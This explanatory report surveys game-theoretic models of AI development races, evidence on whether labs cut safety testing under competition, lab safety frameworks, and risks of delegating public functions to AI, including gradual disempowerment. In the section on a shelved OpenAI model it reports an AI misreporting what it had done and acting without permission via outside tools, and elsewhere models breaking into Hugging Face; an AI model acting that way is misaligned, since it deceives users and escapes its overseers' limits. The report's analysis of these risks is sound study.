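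In the model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. A team that also knows its rivals' capability takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. Both situations become rarer as µ rises, but the chance that every team is weak falls much faster. At high µ, it is therefore more dangerous for teams to know their rivals' capability than to know only their own. At low µ and low enmity, it can be safer.

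In 2013 the paper could argue that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. This no longer describes them well, because developers can compare their rivals' released models on public tests. The gap between leading American and Chinese systems has also become small. In the paper's model, both changes make the race more dangerous.

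### Rivals that can respond to each other

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, but real developers can watch their rivals for years and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Further progress raises each firm's profits but risks a disaster that would permanently end profits for both.

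In this model, a firm continues development if another month would permanently raise its profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of disaster. If the gain is 1% and the risk is 3%, it wants to stop, provided that its rival stops too. The firms then have a coordination problem, because none wants to race, but none wants to stop alone. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic took a similar position in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it.

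If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the growth in profits, but if they find out slowly, both may race forever, which makes an eventual disaster certain. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when each firm strongly suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops. Faster detection usually helps but can backfire, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's decision is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

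*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can pause AI development and start again. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Firms are "pacing" when they advance no faster than safety research.

Suppose that profits would grow 10 percentage points a year faster if both firms raced than if both paced. Suppose also that a firm would gain 20 points a year by racing if its rival's path stayed the same. With a constant risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the results are as follows:

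- **Below 10% a year:** both firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- **Between 10% and 20%:** both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- **Above 20%:** pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If the speed of safety research rose from half to three-quarters of the firms' top speed, the thresholds in this example would fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%.

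Secrecy makes pacing harder because if rivals learn about a new model only when its developer deploys it, the developer can race in private and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before rivals learn about a new model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this delay by letting an outside evaluator track their internal models.

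This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that information increases the danger, but the two cases differ in what teams can do with the information. When each team chooses only once, a team that discovers a close rival can only cut its precautions. If the race goes on for years, the team can also slow down on the condition that its rival does the same, and it needs information to check whether the rival has slowed down.

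So a race is not inevitable without a legal minimum. But the firms in this example would race at a 9% yearly risk of disaster, because they count only the loss of their own profits as harm. People who own no shares in either firm would have good reason to want a stricter limit. The calculation also depends on both firms knowing the risk. If they underestimate it, they may race even when pacing would be better for them.

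### Racing for something that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

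When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they race to build AGI even though it has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explains, in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose three firms are already racing, with a 60% chance of catastrophe. In a catastrophe, every firm loses 100, including those outside the race, and a safe victory is worth 50 to the winner. Winning has an expected value of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40. A fourth firm expects −60 if it stays out. If it joins, has a one-in-four chance of winning and does not change the risk, it expects −55. It therefore joins, although it would much prefer that nobody raced.

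This could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and still invest billions in development. They may also sincerely want regulation, since a rule for everyone would free them from the pressure to keep up. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) similarly argues that companies have a reason to set common standards themselves if they would all benefit from a more careful industry.

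In the model, limiting developers' computing power would always delay AGI, but it would not always make it safer. More resources per firm can make AGI safer in a market with few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but make it more dangerous in a crowded market. Mergers could therefore reduce the risk, but they would also reduce the competition that keeps prices down and gives customers a choice.

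### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. The paper models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of a machine learning engineer and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but postpones the reward and reduces the laboratory's chance of becoming the market leader.

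In the main scenario, the three racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the single pace that maximised their joint profits, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

Gan identifies two ways competition makes laboratories go faster. They compete for market leadership, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, here a third, which economists call an externality.

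| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 33% |
| They race, but speed does not help to win the market | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 6% |
| One laboratory adopts the common pace, the others do not | 35% at the other two | 57% |

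Removing the contest for the market first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The average of the two is 65%, but this is just one way to divide up a joint effect, because each cause makes the other worse. Neither cause produces anything like the full race on its own.

In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. The other two also slow down, but not by much. This result is less hopeful than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that a firm can sometimes make the whole race safer by credibly committing to go slower. Still, one laboratory's restraint in Gan's model lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points.

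The paper also tests a rule close to a safety floor. In the main scenario, each laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If all three must spend 25%, they move computing power from customers to capability research, which rises from 50% to 75% of the total. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but with a common limit on capability research as well, it would be 4%. The 2013 model could not show this difference because in that model more safety always means less speed. A law that requires spending on safety but leaves companies free to speed up capability research may lose part of its benefit.

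These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever value would make the laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model can therefore be used to estimate how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it doesn't measure the contest's actual strength.

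The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule reduces that chance to about 4%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If the danger is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits the assumed race, because impatience and the externality alone would make the laboratories go faster than the race assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. These estimates do not assume a fast takeoff, so they are not directly comparable, but they make the main scenario look pessimistic.

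### Where the assumptions are weakest

The assumption of a single winner matters most. It is plausible if the first developer of a very powerful AI can use it to stay ahead permanently, and many people who describe AI as a race between the United States and China believe something like this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agrees that at most one country could win such a race, but cites analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. In today's market, several companies sell models of similar quality, and customers can switch between them. If coming second is still profitable, enmity is low and the leader has less reason to reduce safety effort.

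In the extreme case where every laboratory published its findings immediately, according to Gan, no laboratory could get ahead, and all of them would slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also doesn't account for foreign rivals or people intent on misuse, who would gain the same abilities from publication.

Having several successful developers is still risky, because if each releases a powerful AI system, carelessness by any one of them could cause a disaster. The 2013 model does not include this risk. It assumes that only the winner builds anything dangerous, so the losers' precautions don't matter.

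Some safety work also makes a product better, so safety does not always slow a company down. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that cheaper computing power makes AI safer if extra computing improves safety faster than it improves performance, and less safe if the reverse is true.

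The assumption that everyone knows each other's capabilities is only partly true. Outsiders can test a released model, but a company's best internal model may be months ahead of it. A developer may therefore wrongly think it has a comfortable lead, or cut its tests in response to a rival that has fallen behind. People may also react to falling behind in ways the equations don't include. In a laboratory race game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

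### When rivalry makes AI safer

Competition can increase safety if customers can see how safe a product is and care about it. The 2013 model can be changed slightly to include this effect. Suppose that each unit of safety still lowers a team's score by one unit, but that customers who notice the extra care restore a fraction w of that loss. The leader's safety then becomes Δ/(e(1 − w)). In the earlier example, where the lead Δ was 0.2 and the enmity e was 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.4 and the risk of disaster was 60%. If customers restore half of the loss, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. If they restore more than the full loss, each team gains by being safer than its rival, and competition raises safety.

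Customers soon notice when a chatbot invents court cases, but not when its developer has skipped the search for hidden dangers. A company under competitive pressure will therefore tend to move effort from finding hidden dangers to fixing visible faults. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly predicts that fierce competition will lead frontier developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because that work is hard to separate from improving the product. It also argues that they neglect research on unlikely but catastrophic risks.

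Users may stop checking whether a product is safe even when they are able to. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated dealings between developers and users, who can either trust a product or check it at a small cost. Suppose a developer earns 10 each time someone uses its product, safety costs it 2, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 1. If users never check, an unsafe product brings in 9 per use and a safe one 8, so the developer chooses the unsafe one. If users check every time and leave after one bad experience, an unsafe developer earns 9 once and then nothing, while a safe one keeps earning 8 per use and soon makes more in total.

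Once most products are safe, checking seems like a waste of money to users, so they start to trust products and unsafe ones become profitable again. With a penalty of 3, an unsafe product would bring in only 7, so a safe one would be more profitable even if users trusted completely. In this model, AI becomes safe and widely used when the penalty is larger than the cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally.

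The model assumes that the authorities notice an unsafe product and impose the penalty. For dangers that customers cannot see, this requires a regulator that can examine the AI model itself or make the developer's test results available to someone who can judge them. The EU's AI Office has the power to examine AI models, but officials in California and New York do not.

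## Whether AI developers cut safety work under competition

The evidence on whether competition weakens safety work, as the racing models predict, comes from a game played by volunteers, from surveys and from the conduct of a few companies. Researchers cannot test the prediction directly by removing competition for some AI developers and comparing how much testing they do. Company conduct is the most relevant evidence but also the hardest to interpret, because a company that shortens its tests may be trying to keep up with a rival or may have better tests.

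### A race game with volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026 by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes an online game that 340 people completed. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Each player ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of game money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The company that had moved furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split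 it.

The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Even a small cut in safety could greatly increase a player's expected payoff. If two players in the 90% group both choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and each gets 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them, so the expected payoff is about 99 units.

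From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, or that a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would influence their choices.

The findings about rivals come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 67% chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

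The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. Chance alone would produce an effect that large about 5% of the time, or 11% if the analysis leaves out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were no more careful than those who were behind. The effect of the rival's last move is also less certain in an analysis that allows for some pairs being generally less careful than others. There it raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by only about a third and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

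A bigger problem is that every player had a rival. Unsafe paid twice as much as Safe even when both players chose the same option, so some people may have picked Unsafe for the money rather than to win the race. A version in which people developed the technology alone, with the same pay and the same risk, would show how much competition adds to unsafe choices.

Companies could be more careful than the volunteers, because they have safety staff, lawyers, a reputation to protect and far more than £2 at stake. But they could also be less careful, because much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on outsiders, while a volunteer who took risks could lose only their own winnings. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that people who see a rival take a shortcut are more inclined to take one themselves.

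### What experts and employees believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's answers and reasons. From September to November 2025, the experts rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

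Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They thought practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce this to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. They may therefore see competitive dynamics as unusually easy to fix, although the fall may also be large because the initial estimate was high.

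These ratings do not show that competition makes companies cut safety work, because the survey's definition of an AI race already included that effect. It described a race as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems." Participants judged how much damage such a race would do and were not asked to identify a company that had skipped a test.

The figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Each expert also rated only risks in their own field. When all participants picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

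People who work at the laboratories know more than outsiders about what happens there. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The request is consistent with wanting to slow down but feeling unable to do so alone. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration replied by applying the same reasoning to countries, saying that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

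The statement is better evidence about speed than about safety work. A researcher could sign it because AI seems to be advancing too fast for anyone to control, even if their own employer has never shortened a test. Companies may also have a legal reason for asking the government to act. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that cooperation between rival laboratories may attract scrutiny under US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. Some cooperation still happens between rivals, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

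### Safety frameworks that mention rivals

Some developers' safety rules take into account what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not allow the company to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For "Critical" capability, the next level up, it also requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line.

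OpenAI promised to confirm that the danger had changed before making any adjustment, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Such a clause can make sense even for a company that doesn't care about market share. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop ten attacks a year if no other model could help the attackers. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and eight of the ten attackers switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards stop only two attacks a year but cost as much and annoy as many honest customers as before.

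If every company reasons this way, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all the others. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would keep its standard above that developer's, but not necessarily at its original level.

Other leading developers have had similar clauses. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. These clauses only give permission, which a company may never use.

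In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It had made that promise in 2023, in the first version of its safety policy. The third version, which removed the promise, also separated the measures Anthropic would take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry, and added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

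Anthropic gave two reasons for the revision besides competition. It said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Changed beliefs about what tests can prove may therefore explain part of the revision, but not all of it. Time reported that Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Making a delay depend on being in the lead addresses the fear of losing to a less careful rival, not doubts about testing.

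This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment and naming its rivals as a reason. But the change is in what Anthropic promised, which may differ from what it does. Comparing the safeguards on models it released before and after February 2026 could help show whether its practice changed too, after allowing for the greater danger of the later models.

Frameworks have also become stricter. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI decided in 2026 that its original framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own. It introduced requirements for safe development that increase with the level of risk. New laws can also prompt changes. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the requirements of California and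 the EU.

A fair test of the effect of competition would therefore need to include all the revisions, not just the famous ones. Researchers could label each revision as looser or stricter without knowing its date, then check whether the looser ones tend to follow a rival's release.

### Late safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. The report describes the tests they ran and what they found. In 2025, three of the leading American developers released models without one.

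| Model | Release | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Google called the first release experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate report | OpenAI said that it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | xAI gave no full explanation, but an adviser said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities |

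Google may have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, and published the report three weeks later only because the results took that long to write up. During those weeks, people were already using the model, and outsiders could not check whether the testing had been adequate.

OpenAI's explanation is the most convincing of the three, because two days after GPT-4.1 the company released a more capable model, o3, with a safety report. Google's is weaker, because calling a model experimental doesn't make it less dangerous, at least once the public can use it.

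Competition gives a company a motive to launch a model before publishing its safety report, because an early launch attracts far more customers than a report does. A shortage of staff or a preference for secrecy would also delay reports. If competition is the cause, reports should come later for models launched within days of a rival's than for models launched in months with few rival launches, but three cases are far too few to test this.

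### Shorter tests

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some of those testing o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with rivals. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

In an earlier case, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the model's May 2024 launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It announced the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests rivalry, though a company might choose the same date just for the publicity.

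The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. A program can try 100,000 dangerous requests overnight, while a person trying 50 a day would get through about 9,000 in six months. GPT-4 may also have needed unusually long tests because it was so much more capable than earlier models.

Automated testing works best on dangers testers already know to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A one-week schedule would have missed them, unless the new methods can find such capabilities faster.

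An outside evaluator could settle this point by having one team test a model on the company's short schedule and another continue testing for six months after the release. If the second team found almost nothing new, OpenAI's explanation would be right. If it found several serious problems, the short schedule would have reduced safety. To find out whether competition caused the short schedule, researchers would have to compare the company's schedules for models that faced an imminent rival launch with its schedules for models that did not.

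### Comparing the developers

Developers selling to the same customers differ in how careful they are, according to the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade companies. This suggests that competition alone does not decide how much care they take. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received some form of D. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI much more powerful than today's.

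The three companies with the best grades also had some of the most capable models, which fits the idea that companies that are behind take less care. But a successful company can afford a larger safety team, and some companies publish much more than others for the experts to assess. Anthropic's founders also cared about safety before they had any market position to defend. It would be better to compare one company's grades over several years and check whether they drop when it falls behind its rivals.

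Safety policies have spread among AI developers while competition has intensified. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine developers, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, whose policies set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards). A simple race to the bottom would not produce this pattern. However, METR compared only the written policies, and a policy puts little burden on a company until it forces a delay.

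### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold.

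Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. No US law required the cancellation, and OpenAI was releasing models quickly, with three others, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, launched that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

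Those launches also meant that OpenAI had less to lose from the decision. It already had a new flagship model on sale, and it told Zeff that it would concentrate on making future, more capable models safer. A company with nothing else to sell, or one that had just fallen behind, would have lost much more by waiting.

Companies also have a commercial reason to fix faults like these, because customers notice them. A business will soon complain if an AI agent falsely reports that a job is done, so OpenAI could have shelved the model just to protect its sales. A danger that customers would not notice, or would even pay for, would be a harder test of a company's caution.

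### Other delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level" in a model called Astra, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress. A model at that level could attack well-defended computer systems without instructions on how to do it. Some customers would pay for an AI with that ability, but OpenAI tightened its security controls and, according to TechSpot, slowed the model's release.

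OpenAI had already paused some of its training before it announced its stricter requirements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause because its models broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When OpenAI announced the requirements, it had not said when its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, would resume. A training pause is a bigger sacrifice than a late launch because it also delays later models.

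However, OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that summer. The break-in had exposed it to lawsuits and bad publicity. TechSpot notes that the company announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against developers that did not slow down. The delay to GPT-6 Astra also seems to have been short, since OpenAI launched it in September. A pause by a developer that had not had an accident or been threatened by a senator would be stronger evidence of restraint.

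Anthropic has described its own position in similar terms. In November 2026, a spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us," and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The delay is better evidence than the statement about what the company might do, because Anthropic gave up time to improve security. But the spokesperson did not say how long the delay lasted, and three days would be much weaker evidence than three months.

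Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources were anonymous, and the fear was about what executives might do in future, so it does not show that either company has already put profit first. It does suggest that people close to these decisions doubt the companies would keep their promises of restraint if they faced a large enough financial loss.

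Staff at both companies have also discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use. The developer would give up the revenue from selling such a model, but could still use it to write code, run experiments and build the next model, and so keep most of the advantage that matters in a race. This would reduce the risk to customers without slowing the company down. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

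## Handing critical functions to AI without legal safeguards

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still have little say in how customers use it. Customers such as benefits agencies, stock exchanges and armies decide how much authority to give the model, and they can give it too much even if it works well.

Suppose a benefits agency has 100 caseworkers who each decide 20 claims a day, spending 24 minutes per claim. It buys a program that recommends a decision on every claim, and cuts the team to ten people who approve or reject the recommendations. Each of them now has 200 claims a day and 2.4 minutes for each one.

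In that time a caseworker can read the recommendation but not the claimant's file. Because the program is usually right, approving every recommendation usually gives the right result, and it takes less effort than writing down reasons for disagreeing. The United Nations panel warns that users often treat confident language as a sign of reliability, so a well-written explanation makes approval even more tempting. The program in effect makes the decisions, although the agency formally still has human review.

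The agency then becomes dependent on the program, although no manager ever had to decide that the program should have the final say. Experienced caseworkers leave, and recruits never learn to decide claims on their own. If the agency later discovers that the program rejects many valid claims, it must hire and train 90 people while 2,000 new claims arrive every day.

### When delegation looks worthwhile

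A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, shows when an agency would take the first step. It delegates a task to AI if

b + l > σph

Here b is the money the agency saves, l is what it loses by waiting while rivals delegate, p is the chance of a serious error, h is the harm from such an error, and σ is the share of that harm the agency bears.

Suppose b = 2, l = 3, p = 0.05 and h = 200. The expected harm, ph, is then 10.

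| Share of harm the agency bears (σ) | Loss from waiting (l) | Agency's gain (b + l) | Agency's expected cost (σph) | Does it delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

When the agency has rivals, it delegates if it bears less than half of the harm. That threshold falls to a fifth when it has none. Competition therefore makes premature delegation more likely, but an agency that bears only a tenth of the harm will delegate even without rivals.

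A law could change the agency's decision by requiring compensation, which raises σ, the share of the harm the agency bears. It could also require testing before use, which can lower the probability of harm, p, and a quick appeal, which can lower the size of the harm, h. If appeals reduced h from 200 to 40, the expected harm would fall to 2, and the agency would be right to delegate even if it bore all of that harm. A law can lower l, the loss from waiting, only if it also binds the agency's rivals.

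The timing of a law matters too. Suppose rebuilding the old department would cost 6. An agency that has already delegated would go back only if its expected cost exceeded 5 + 6 = 11. A law that made the agency bear all the harm would raise that cost to 10, which is enough to stop it from delegating but not enough to make it reverse the decision later.

The rule assumes that officials know the chance of an error. If they wrongly believe it is 1% instead of 5%, they will expect harm of only 2 and delegate even when they bear all the harm.

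### The argument that competition pushes people out

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and co-authors argue that companies whose managers refuse to rely on AI will fall behind those that let it guide decisions, and they expect the loss from waiting to keep growing. Once AI determines how fast business moves, rivals need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid. The paper describes the loss of control as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

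Armies face the strongest pressure in this account, because giving up AI could lose them a war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an earlier paper by Hendrycks and co-authors, adds that AI speeds up combat, which gives commanders less time to decide and another reason to delegate decisions to it. In its hypothetical example, leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they automate and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. They might automate, although every country would be safer if none did.

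Kulveit and co-authors make a broader argument about what they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies most of these, that reason weakens. *Position*, the conference version of their paper, gives the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Kulveit and co-authors think gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

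*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the loss of skills as natural selection. People who keep skills that do not depend on AI have slightly fewer children in normal times, but only they have children when AI systems fail. This selection preserves some independence, but perhaps not enough for people to keep AI under control. An agency faces a similar tradeoff when it pays to train caseworkers to work without its AI program, because the training looks like waste in every year that the program works.

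The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* disputes that competition leads to careless adoption. Most accidents harm people in the country that adopted the system, so a government has little to gain from being careless. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race in the same way to build nuclear power stations, whose accidents would happen at home. Carelessness can hurt companies too. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo became the leader in safety, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

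The essay admits that social media turned out differently, because researchers still disagree about how much harm its recommendation algorithms do. It also leaves out military AI, where it accepts the concern is real. A government may also suffer little from an accident at home if the victims are poor or unpopular.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that writers such as Kulveit include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. People also form opposition movements, sue and vote governments out, and any of these can reverse a trend. This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less informative about how much harm happens before the opposition wins.

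On the forum LessWrong, several readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that power was more likely to end up with a few people than with AI. One argued that if AI ran every company obediently, shareholders would still own the profits and decide how to spend them. That would do little for people who owned no shares. Another reader doubted that obedient AI would be enough, because it could satisfy people's unwise wishes without making them wiser.

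*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. Airline passengers, for example, cannot fly the plane, but they can choose another airline and rely on a regulator that can ground the fleet. Benefit claimants usually cannot switch to another agency, so a right of appeal and an authority that can suspend the program matter more to them.

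### What governments disclose about their own AI

Outsiders can rarely tell how much authority governments have given to AI. Governments often ask companies to explain their AI without disclosing the systems they use themselves. The Global Center on AI Governance found that only 18% of the 135 countries in its index, or about 24, require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. This was the lowest result for any indicator, although 58% of countries had some kind of framework on AI transparency.

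The index also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries, about a quarter. The true number is probably higher, because misuse is hard to find where nobody has to disclose anything. A country with a free press and active courts may also look worse than one where journalists cannot investigate. Misuse is also different from premature delegation, because a government can misuse a system that is accurate and ready for use, for example by spying on its critics.

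Governments may have to disclose the AI systems they use even without an AI law. Derechos Digitales' *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (2026) argues that existing commitments on access to information and personal data already require this, and that countries are failing to comply. They could also fail to comply with a new statute. A statute that required a public register would help more, because anyone could check whether a known system was missing from it.

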